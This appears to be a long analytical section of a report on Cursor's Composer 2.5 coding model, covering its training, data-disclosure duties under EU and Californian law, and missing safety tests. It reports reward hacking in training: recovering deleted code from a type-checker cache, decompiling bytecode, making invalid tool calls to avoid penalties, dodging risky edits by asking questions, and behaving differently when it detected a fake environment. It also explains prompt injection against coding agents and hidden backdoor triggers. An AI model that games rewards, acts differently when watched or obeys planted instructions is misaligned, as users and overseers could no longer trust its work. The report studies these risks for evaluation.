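*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in October, is the closest public counterpart to Cursor's method. It describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding tasks with two kinds of reminder. One applied to the whole attempt and drew on the final test results. The other applied only to the next decision, as Cursor's hints appear to. The model learned from reminders only when it had failed a task. When it succeeded, it learned to repeat what it had done.

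The trained model solved 11.3 percentage points more tasks than the original Qwen model, on average, across three versions of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench. On 200 other tasks, it made 222 errors such as ignoring a tool's feedback or editing the wrong files, compared with the original model's 446. But Luo and colleagues had also trained their model on 8,000 successful attempts and 2,000 examples of following reminders before the main method began, so some of the gain must come from that earlier training.

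### Synthetic tasks and feature deletion

Hints don't help when the training tasks are too easy, because if every attempt succeeds, there is no difference in reward to learn from. In Zhao and colleagues' GRPO run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, within 100 steps more than half of the batches had no variation in reward.

Cursor says it selected and created harder problems throughout the run because Composer began to get most of its training problems right. The 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks was part of this effort. If Cursor kept its rule of never using a task twice, it also needed more tasks to train for longer. The increase doesn't show how much harder the tasks became.

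The one method Cursor describes is feature deletion, in which Composer rebuilds a feature that an agent has removed from a working codebase. The agent has to keep the rest of the program running, and the tests that covered the original feature determine Composer's reward. (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the deletion itself as the task, but in Cursor's account it is only the preparation.)

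This is a clever way to make tasks with little human work. The original code proves that a solution exists, and a program can check the answer. An agent can also make a task harder by removing a larger feature or one that spans more files.

This approach also has weaknesses. Tests rarely check everything a feature should do, so a model can pass them with code that a programmer would reject. If the codebase is public, the base model may have seen the missing code during pretraining and only need to recall it. The agent that removes the code may also leave traces of it, and Composer learned to look for them.

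### The two cases of reward hacking

In one case, Composer found a cache left by a Python type checker, a tool that looks for mismatches such as passing text to a function that takes a number. Type checkers save their analysis of each function so they don't have to repeat it. The agent had deleted the function but not its record in the cache. Composer worked out the cache's format and recovered the function's signature, which is its name, inputs and outputs.

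In the other, the model found Java bytecode, which is compiled code that people can't easily read. Composer converted it back into readable code and used that to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library.

Neither case is as clearly reward hacking as changing the tests to make them pass. A signature only describes how to call a function, so Composer presumably still had to write the function. If the task description didn't give the name that the tests used, finding the signature may have been the only reliable way to pass. Programmers also decompile libraries for legitimate reasons. Still, Cursor presented both cases as unexpected reward hacking, and it knew what each task was meant to teach.

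Cursor deserves credit for publishing the two examples, but they don't show how common the behaviour was. The model may have done this in a handful of rollouts or in a large share of the deletion tasks. Cursor found the cases with "agentic monitoring tools", which presumably means AI agents that read the rollouts. It doesn't explain how the tools work or estimate how many cases they missed.

Cursor also doesn't say what it did about the shortcuts. Deleting leftover caches before each task would be easy, and the replication plan proposes this. Compiled libraries are harder to remove because the program may need them to run. Cursor could instead have withheld the reward from attempts that used a shortcut, or discarded the affected tasks. If it did nothing, successful shortcuts would have received the same reward as genuine solutions, and training would have made them more common.

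Customers can't tell whether the released model still behaves this way. Searching a real project for old caches would usually be harmless and sometimes useful. A broader habit of satisfying the tests rather than the request would be more serious, because users often rely on tests to judge whether the code works. Cassano said on the podcast that the model could sometimes detect when it was in a fake environment and would then try tricks to get a better reward, which makes it hard to predict what behavior continues outside training. If the model cheats only in training, it might cause customers little trouble, but tests in artificial environments would also be a poor guide to how it behaves for them.

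### Muon and the split layout

The last part of the launch post covers continued pretraining and is the most technical. AdamW, the optimizer Cursor used for Composer 2, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Its replacement, Muon, works on a whole matrix, a rectangular table of parameters, and makes the change similarly strong in different directions. If a proposed change is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, Muon makes the two strengths roughly equal, so that the weaker direction also has an effect. Muon approximates this step, called orthogonalization, with the Newton–Schulz method, which needs little more than repeated matrix multiplication, something AI chips do very quickly.

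Cursor applies Muon separately to each expert and to each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. Muon requires complete matrices, but the matrices of a model this size are split across many chips. Cursor's software collects the pieces of each matrix on one chip, performs the calculation and sends the results back. While some matrices are in transit, it works on others. This gives the same result as ordinary Muon but wastes less time.

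Cursor also uses different layouts for the experts and the rest of the model. The training system keeps several copies of the model and splits each copy over a group of chips. The experts contain most of the parameters, so Cursor spreads them over large groups. It keeps the much smaller remainder in small groups, often within a single machine or rack, where communication is faster. The separate layouts also let Cursor use the same 8 chips to split long sequences in two and divide the experts eight ways, which would take 16 chips with a single layout.

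This last part is less new than the post suggests, because the *Composer 2 Technical Report* already describes separate layouts for expert and non-expert parameters, with the same two-way and eight-way splits during continued pretraining. Muon is the clearer change. Its 0.2-second step shows that the software is fast, but Cursor doesn't compare the results with AdamW. Muon may have produced a better model, or a similar one with less compute.

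### What another team could reproduce

Another team could use all of these ideas. It could download Kimi K2.5, build feature-deletion tasks from public code and adapt the software that Zhao and colleagues released for self-distillation. To reproduce Composer 2.5 itself, it would have to fill in many missing details.

| Part of the training | What Cursor described | What another team would have to guess |
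|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Three phases and their sequence lengths (for Composer 2), Muon | Number of tokens, learning rate, length of each phase |
| Reinforcement learning | How it compares attempts, form of the length penalty (for Composer 2) | Attempts per task, *k* and *q*, weight of each reward, number of steps |
| Textual feedback | The basic steps and one example of a hint | Who or what writes the hints, how it chooses turns, direction of KL, λ, whether the teacher changes |
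| Synthetic tasks | Feature deletion | Number of tasks, other methods, how it removes faulty tasks |
| Muon and sharding | How it divides the work between chips | Number of chips, total time per step |

The source of the hints is probably the biggest gap in Cursor's description. A simple program can respond to a missing tool with a list of available ones, but it can't explain why a paragraph is confusing. Cursor would need a person or a capable model to find that kind of problem and write the hint. If it used another company's model, that model's judgement would have influenced Composer's style, and the feedback would no longer come only from Composer. The replication plan calls the source of the hints the most important open question, which is partly why it leaves the feedback method for a later version. According to the plan, a first attempt would probably have to rely on fixed templates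 for tool errors, and so would test only the easy case.

The weight λ could matter almost as much. If it is too small, the hints have no effect, and if it is too large, the model may adopt the preferred style but get worse at solving the task. Hübotter and colleagues found that the right balance depends on the model. Combining their method with GRPO helped a very small model but slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one. Cursor's hints cover only selected turns, so it can't drop the ordinary reward and must have chosen some balance between the reward and the hints.

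Luo and colleagues show that a fuller description is possible. They name the public datasets they used, give the number of tasks from each, write out the loss and state the direction of the KL divergence. They also say that they discard reminders that would reveal the reference solution. Their model is much smaller than Composer, and they had no commercial secrets to protect, but Cursor could state most of these details just as easily.

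Cursor was more open about its experiments for the previous model, Composer 2. It said when announcing the *Composer 2 Technical Report* that the report included ablations, and the clearest example is the test of continued pretraining on a small Qwen model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor changed the optimizer, the tasks and the feedback at about the same time and trained for longer, so it's impossible to tell from the benchmark gains which of these changes mattered. Cursor could test the synthetic tasks and Muon on a small model, as Frans, Rush and colleagues did with the feedback method, without revealing any of its data.

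## Checking the training data and the legal duty to describe it

Cursor has described Composer 2.5's training data only in broad terms. It has not named any dataset, codebase or data supplier, and most of what it has published about data concerns Composer 2. The European Union and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Californian law very probably covers Composer 2.5 and, judging by Cursor's own compute figures, the European one probably does too.

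### What Cursor has described

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the data for continued pretraining as a "large code-dominated data mix". It doesn't give the number of tokens, the share that was code, the sources or the filtering method. It describes the worked examples at the end of that stage only as "targeted coding tasks".

The training data probably didn't include Cursor's private code. The team tracked training by measuring how well the model predicted that code, which would have been a poor test if the model had already seen it. The team also called the code an "uncontaminated source" when comparing base models. For Composer 2.5, Cursor hasn't repeated even the general description of the data, although it changed the optimizer and could have changed the data mix too.

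Cursor designed the reinforcement learning tasks for Composer 2 to match the most common uses of its product, and a chart in the report divides the tasks by category. Those uses include changing code, answering questions, writing plans, fixing version control problems and watching long-running jobs. Cursor presumably studied its customers' requests, at least in aggregate, to learn which uses were common. It could have done that without training on anyone's session, but it doesn't explain where the individual tasks came from.

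For Composer 2.5, Cursor adds that it made synthetic tasks in several ways, all "grounded in real codebases". It describes only one, feature deletion, in which the model rebuilds a part removed from a working program. This method needs codebases with many tests. Cursor could have taken them from public repositories, bought them, or used its own or its customers' projects. The people who wrote the code have an interest in knowing which source Cursor used. Public code usually comes with a licence, and lawyers still disagree about what that means for training, while customers' code is often confidential.

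The choice of codebases also affects how far readers can trust the public benchmark scores. SWE-bench Multilingual uses real bugs from open-source projects. If Cursor made its training tasks by deleting features from the same projects, Composer 2.5 was trained on code used in the test, even if its training didn't include the answers. Cursor could rule this out by stating that it had excluded those projects.

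### Training on customers' sessions

Cursor also trains Composer on how customers respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately but can't simulate the programmer nearly as well, while real sessions include both.

Each cycle starts with a version of Composer that customers are already using. Cursor's software records what they do with Composer's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's parameters and runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, to make sure nothing has become much worse. If the results are good, customers get the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short partly so that the data comes from the same model it is training, or nearly the same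 one, which makes the training more reliable.

Cursor offered these checkpoints through Auto, a setting in which it chooses the model for the user. It reported results for Composer 1.5 from a test that gave different versions to different users.

| Measure for Composer 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

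The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error. But the measures show what kind of information it collects. Cursor has to look at the code again after the agent has finished to find out whether an edit has stayed in the codebase, and it has to judge the tone or content of the user's next message to count dissatisfied follow-ups.

The model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer later learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward.

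Neither the launch post nor the product page makes clear whether Cursor used this method for Composer 2.5. If Cursor started from the original Kimi parameters, whatever Composer 1.5 had learned from customers would not have carried over automatically. Cursor could still have trained the new model on recorded sessions, or begun the five-hour cycles after release.

### What Privacy Mode excludes

Jackson and colleagues don't say whose sessions they used or mention Privacy Mode, the setting that controls training on customers' data. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor will not train on customers' data if they have Privacy Mode on. If they turn it off, Cursor may store their codebase data, prompts, code snippets and actions in the editor, and use them to train its models.

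Cursor's *Privacy and data* help page states that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* (Martisiute, 2026) explains that individuals choose their own setting when they sign up.

| Customer | Privacy Mode | May Cursor train on the sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual who allows training | Off | Yes |
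| Individual who doesn't | On | No |
| Team with the default setting | On | No, unless a member turns it off |
| Team whose administrator enforces the setting | On | No |

In its terms of service, Cursor promises not to train on customers' content unless they have "explicitly agreed", according to a September 2026 copy in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. But customers can allow training by accident, as Martisiute, who writes about privacy for a living, says she did.

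If Cursor used sessions for Composer 2.5, they probably came mostly from individuals and teams that had changed the default. Large companies would have contributed little, so the model may have learned less about how their programmers work. Sessions from individuals can also include other people's code. For example, a freelancer who leaves Privacy Mode off may be giving Cursor a client's code, and the client may never have heard of the setting.

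Cursor may still keep some data when Privacy Mode is on, in two cases, neither of which allows the data to be used for training. If an automated check flags a conversation as possible abuse, Cursor or another model provider may keep it for investigation. If a customer has Cursor index a codebase so that the agent can search it, Cursor deletes the readable code after processing it but may keep file names and embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each piece of code.

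Cursor trained Composer 2.5 before 18 May 2026, and the terms that applied then may have differed from the current ones. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) records a revision on 10 June and another change that added SpaceXAI to the providers whose policies customers should check. More importantly, customers who had Privacy Mode off can tell from the terms that Cursor was allowed to train on their work, but not whether it did.

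### What Composer inherited from Kimi

Composer also learned from the data that Moonshot used to train Kimi. Moonshot has published the number of tokens, but Cursor can't recover a list of sources from the parameters. Even a complete account of Cursor's own data would leave out much of what the model learned from.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, which means training a model to imitate Claude's answers. Developers often distil their own larger models into smaller ones, which is uncontroversial, but Anthropic's objection is that a competitor copied its model without permission.

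The accusation comes from a competitor and concerns Moonshot's conduct, not Cursor's. Linking it to Composer would require showing that Claude's answers went into K2.5, or into the K2 model that Moonshot built it from. Composer inherited nothing from those answers if Moonshot used them only for an experiment or a later model. If they went into K2.5, some of Composer's programming skill may come indirectly from Claude, which Cursor sells in the same editor, and Cursor's further training wouldn't have reliably removed that skill.

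Cursor had few ways to find out whether Kimi was distilled from Claude. It could have asked Moonshot or Fireworks for a written assurance, and perhaps it did. It could also have tested whether Kimi shares Claude's unusual wrong answers, since the Stemma method of Zhang and colleagues treats distilled models as related. But the test couldn't have distinguished deliberate copying from training on ordinary web data, which includes answers and code from Claude that people have posted online.

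Cursor could have known about the accusation, since Anthropic made it before Composer 2 was released in March and three months before Composer 2.5. Neither the launch post nor the product page for Composer 2.5 mentions it. Cursor may have thought it unwise to comment on a dispute between two of its suppliers, but a sentence on what assurances it had received would have helped customers.

Customers use Claude inside Cursor, so the code that Cursor may store when Privacy Mode is off will include code that Claude wrote. There is no public evidence that Cursor trained Composer on this code, and Cursor hasn't said whether it filters out such code.

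### The one-third rule in the EU

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary must follow the Commission's template and is partly meant to help copyright holders find out whether developers have used their work.

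A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued before the duties took effect, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), regulators will decide this case by case, but will generally presume such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the threshold as a rule of thumb.

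Let *B* again be the compute used to train Kimi. The threshold is then *B* / 3. The table compares it with the amounts of training compute that Cursor's figures imply.

| | Cursor's training | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 3*B* | 9 times |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.7*B* | 17 times |

A modifier reaches the threshold when its own training makes up a quarter of the total, because *B* / 3 is a quarter of *B* + *B* / 3. Cursor puts its share at 85%, and the doubts about that figure are too small to matter here. Even if Cursor measured chip running time instead of operations, its chips would have had to do one-seventeenth as much work per hour as Moonshot's for its share to fall to a quarter.

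Cursor couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that it doesn't know how much compute Moonshot used. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The rough estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Cursor's part of Composer 2.5 is about ten times the higher threshold.

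When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold. Composer 2.5 far exceeds it, and its lead over Kimi on Terminal-Bench suggests that its capabilities also changed significantly.

Cursor might reply that Composer is a coding tool and not a general-purpose model, much as Aman Sanger said of Composer 2. This is Cursor's best argument, but it doesn't look strong. Composer takes instructions in ordinary language, answers questions and writes plans, and it began as a general-purpose model built by Moonshot. Cursor would have to show that its training had removed most of those wider abilities, and it has published no test of them.

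The estimated total for Composer 2.5, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is also above 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reports that a provider of such a model has to notify the EU's AI Office without delay. This conclusion is less certain because the estimate is rough. Cursor's training could have taken an eighth or less of the compute estimated for it, which would put the total below 10²⁵.

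The deadlines don't give Cursor extra time. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and only models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), its powers include demanding documents, getting access to models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On Cursor's reported annualized revenue of $2 billion, 3% would be $60 million. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but it still lists the guidelines and the template for training summaries as current.

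If Cursor is a provider, it would have to summarize only the data it added, because recital 109 of the Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification. Moonshot would have to describe Kimi's data.

Neither the launch post nor the product page for Composer 2.5 mentions an EU training summary. Cursor may have published one elsewhere on its website, so the omission isn't evidence of a breach. It would also be unfair to single Cursor out. Before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that large developers were publishing far less than the Act required.

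### California's twelve questions

California's AB 2013 is simpler to apply because it has no compute threshold. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a generative AI system for the public. A substantial modification is a new version or other update that materially changes how the system works or performs, and the law expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. Composer 2.5 fits that description almost exactly. The exemptions are for systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence, and none covers a code editor.

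The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022. Developers had to post documentation for existing systems by 1 January 2026, and must do so for each later version before Californians can use it. Cursor therefore had to post documentation for Composer 2.5 by its launch. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) later restated the section with the same twelve topics. The table compares these topics with what Cursor has disclosed in its launch post, product page and Composer 2 report.

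| Topic in the law | What Cursor has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | "Real codebases", none of them named |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Explained in outline |
| Number of data points, which may be a range | "25x more" synthetic tasks than an unknown number |
| Types of data | Mostly code, and coding tasks (for Composer 2) |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Nothing |
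| Whether Cursor bought or licensed the data | Nothing |
| Personal information | Nothing |
| Aggregate consumer information | Nothing |
| Cleaning and processing | How feature deletion works; nothing on filtering |
| When Cursor collected the data | Nothing |
| When Cursor first used it | Nothing |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes |

Cursor could easily answer several of these questions without helping a competitor. For example, it could say, with a yes or no, whether its data contains personal information and whether it bought any of the data. Customers would also learn something about how Cursor uses their sessions if it answered the question about personal information.

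The law defines training to include testing and validation, so Cursor's documentation may have to cover its test data. That could include the knowledge test it used to choose Kimi. Cursor doesn't say whether the Composer sessions used for that test came from customers or its own staff.

A law that requires documentation before each substantial modification is awkward to apply to real-time RL. Cursor can release several checkpoints a day, and probably few of them change Composer's performance enough to count as substantial modifications. Over weeks, the changes could add up to a material difference even if no single release qualified. The law offers a practical workaround by letting developers give estimates for datasets that keep changing and state that collection is continuing.

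It is less clear whether Cursor would have to describe Kimi's data. The duty covers data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests Cursor would have to describe only its own data. But the detailed list refers to datasets used in the system's "development", which arguably included Kimi's pretraining. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no general exemption for open-weight models, so Moonshot may have to provide its own summary.

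Cursor doesn't mention AB 2013 documentation in the launch post or on the product page either, though it may have posted the document somewhere else. Other companies' documents show that compliance doesn't require much detail. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on all twelve topics, and Anthropic's as more structured. OpenAI groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and Cursor could write something similar quickly.

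AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty. Popular AI reports that a state assembly committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

The law may not survive in its present form. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It also argued that the law violates its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

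The appeal depends largely on how much detail the state can demand. xAI said in its reply to the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answered that it wants only high-level descriptions, which help people compare products, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech organization's brief supporting the law, makes a similar point about informing the public. xAI's argument would be stronger against having to list individual codebases than against having to state that a company used public repositories, and xAI has published a summary of its own data in broad categories.

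The outcome also matters to Cursor because it now belongs to SpaceX, another company Musk runs. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Until it does, developers still have to publish the documentation. A ruling for xAI at this stage would temporarily stop California from enforcing the law against xAI, but would not by itself release Cursor from the law.

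## Checking the safety tests and the concerns about a Chinese base

Cursor does not appear to have published any safety evaluation of Composer 2.5. Its five documents about the release contain none, and its product page still listed no system card in December 2026, although *Model Drop* had complained about the missing card at launch. The closest thing is the launch post's account of reward hacking, which covers shortcuts in training but not what the model might do to a customer's files.

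Cursor may well have run tests without publishing the results. The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models, and they write in *Beijing's AI Playbook* that they reviewed "internal evaluation records". They had requested documents from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, but they don't specify in the foreword which of the three supplied these records. Congress may therefore have seen evaluations of Composer that customers have not.

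### What a safety report on a coding agent covers

A coding agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. The simplest example to test is deleting a user's work. The tester gives the agent a project with unsaved changes and a task that is easiest to finish by deleting them, repeats this many times, and reports how often the changes survive.

The agent also reads text that its user didn't write. An attacker can, for example, hide an instruction in a library's documentation telling any AI agent to copy the project's passwords to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the user's request and the documentation as one stream of tokens and has to judge which parts to obey. If the agent obeys even 2% of such instructions and comes across 50 of them, the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

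To test for insecure code, a developer asks the model for ordinary features that can be built safely or unsafely, such as a database search that takes text from a web form, and then attacks the result. The test must also check that the code works, because a function that does nothing would withstand the attacks. To test for misuse, the developer measures how often the model helps to write malware and how often it refuses legitimate security work.

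OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of the general model GPT-5.2 that OpenAI optimized for coding, much as Cursor did with Kimi. The addendum describes safety training against harmful tasks and prompt injection, as well as protections in the product around the model. A specialized version of an existing model can therefore have its own card, written as a short addition to an earlier one.

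In its card for the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published results for harmful requests in conversation but warned it did not believe these results reflected real-world risk for a coding model. Cursor would therefore need to test what Composer does with files and commands as well as what it refuses to discuss. Cursor should also give results with and without the harness's protections, since some users let an agent run commands without approving each one.

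### Why tests of Kimi would not be enough

Tests of Kimi K2.5 would not fill this gap, because Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's training compute to its own work, and reinforcement learning in particular changes how a model acts. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may become more persistent, which helps when a build fails but not when the model should stop and ask. Programming tasks also seldom reward refusals, so whatever Moonshot taught Kimi about harmful requests could have faded. Cursor's training could equally have made the model safer, for example if some of its written hints discouraged careless commands.

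NVIDIA similarly tells developers on its Kimi K2.5 page that systems built with fine-tuned models need additional testing on data from their intended use.

Further training can remove safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cite an assessment of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. The model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests before modification and 3 to 6% afterwards. The modification cost an estimated $4,400. Unlike Cursor, the people who modified the model were trying to remove its refusals, so the case shows only how little training that can take.

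A model's safety also depends on how a company runs it, even if the parameters stay the same. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a later Kimi model on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active, and on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no such filter. The audit changed both settings at once, so it can't show which one caused any difference in the results. But a company that downloads the parameters doesn't get Moonshot's filter and has to supply its own. Cursor's privacy terms imply that it has an automated check for abuse, but Cursor has not published how well the check works with Composer.

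### What evaluators have measured in Kimi models

Government evaluators have tested several models related to Kimi K2.5. In November 2025 CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot built both Kimi K2 Thinking and K2.5 on Kimi K2. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved. In CVE-Bench, an agent tries to exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench consists of tasks from hacking contests. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model.

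| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 50.5 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 56.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |

These tests measure ability, and finding flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers. The results give customers no special reason to fear Kimi K2 Thinking, since the two closed American models scored higher on all three tests. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on politically sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with 7% in English, an effect that probably comes from the model's origin. Few programmers will ask Composer such questions, and CAISI did not test whether this tendency affects code.

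*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer Moonshot model, released two months after Composer 2.5 came out. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

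Composer 2.5 is based on an older model, so these scores are weak evidence of its abilities. The finding about safeguards is more relevant. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The evaluators switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability, so the result doesn't show that K3 refuses less than those models. But if K2.5 was similarly permissive and Cursor added no refusal training, Composer 2.5 could be permissive too.

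Results for harmful requests outside hacking are mixed. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compares open-weight models by type of harm, including Kimi K2.6, the version after K2.5. Read as failure rates, its figures for hate speech are 13.2% for Kimi, 5.8% for gpt-oss and 26.4% for Google's Gemma 4. For self-harm, they are 13.6% for Kimi and 6.6% for each of the other two. Kimi did worse than both American models on self-harm, but on hate speech it did worse than gpt-oss and better than Gemma 4, so country of origin would have been a poor way to predict the ranking.

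The most relevant concern for a coding tool comes from the committees' report, which, according to Bot Mutiny, cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models produced less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't name Kimi among those models. Unlike many concerns about a model's origin, this one is easy to check. A tester could give Composer the same programming tasks with and without a mention of such subjects and compare the share of answers with security flaws. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 tasks in each group. At the $0.07 per task that Artificial Analysis calculated for the standard version of Composer 2.5, running both groups would cost about $150.

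A deliberately hidden behaviour would be much harder to find. A developer could, in principle, train a model to write safe code except when the prompt contains a particular phrase or company name. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, 1,000 random tests would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Cursor's further training might not remove such a behaviour, because training that never includes the trigger has little effect on how the model responds to it.

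None of these evaluators reported such a trigger in a Kimi model, though their tests were not designed to find one. For now, the suspicion rests on who trained the model. The committees argue that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is a good reason to test more thoroughly. But a system card from Cursor would not persuade someone who believes no test could show that a Chinese model is safe, because they are judging the model only by its origin.

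### Why customers want to know the origin

Customers have reasons to ask about the base model even if no one has found a flaw in it, and the first is compliance. Slashdot reported that some US government departments banned Chinese models in July 2026, though private companies could still use them. A supplier to one of those departments can't follow such a rule if it doesn't know which models its programmers' tools are built on.

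Customers also need to know the base so that, if a researcher finds a weakness in Kimi K2.5, their security staff know Composer might share it. Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, for the same purpose. AI Tool Briefing's *Cursor Composer 2 & Kimi K2.5* proposes an equivalent for AI that lists every model, dataset and outside component. It also advises buyers to ask what licence covers the base, whether the vendor will notify them if it changes the base, and whether they can opt out.

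Coding tools deserve more attention on these concerns than most products because their output ends up in other software. In their April letter to Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee wrote that government, critical infrastructure and national defence increasingly depend on such tools. An unsafe coding pattern in a popular model could appear in thousands of programs whose users have never heard of Cursor.

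Buyers should judge the finished product, but a vendor can fairly ask them to do so only if it publishes tests of that product. Cursor has not published such tests for Composer 2.5, so the base model's origin is one of the few facts a security reviewer has, even though a vendor might argue that naming the base model will mostly stir up prejudice.

### What hosting outside China solves

The usual reply to worries about Chinese models is that a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, or on rented ones in the United States or Europe, without any connection to the original developer. By contrast, using Moonshot's online service would send every request to Moonshot.

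This is a good reply to the fear that Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* described when the inquiry began, that American companies were sharing large amounts of data with AI companies in China. Cursor's partner for Composer is Fireworks, an American company, and there is no public evidence that customers' code reaches Moonshot. Customers have to trust Cursor and its hosts on this because they can't inspect the servers.

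The reply does not cover a risk specific to agents. Unlike a chatbot that can only return text, Composer can run commands, including ones that send files over the internet. If the model had a hidden behaviour or obeyed a planted instruction, it could send out code from the customer's computer, wherever the model itself was running. Limiting the agent's network access and logging its commands would help against this.

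| Concern | Does hosting in the US or Europe solve it? |
|---|---|
| Moonshot receives customers' code | Yes, if the host passes nothing on |
| Moonshot cuts off access to the model | Largely, because the downloaded copy keeps working |
| The agent sends data out through a command | No, this takes limits on its network access |
| Insecure code or weak refusals from earlier training | No, this takes tests of Composer itself |
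| A hidden trigger in the parameters | No, and tests may miss it |
| Moonshot copied an American model | No |
| A customer's rules ban Chinese models | Only if the rules concern where the data goes |

Moonshot's alleged copying has become a larger political issue since Composer 2.5 came out. In July, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. That accusation can't apply to Composer 2.5, which Cursor finished before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's own accusation, made in February, is early enough to be relevant. But even if Claude's answers did go into K2.5, that would be a dispute about property, not evidence that Composer writes unsafe code.

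### SpaceX and the models trained from scratch

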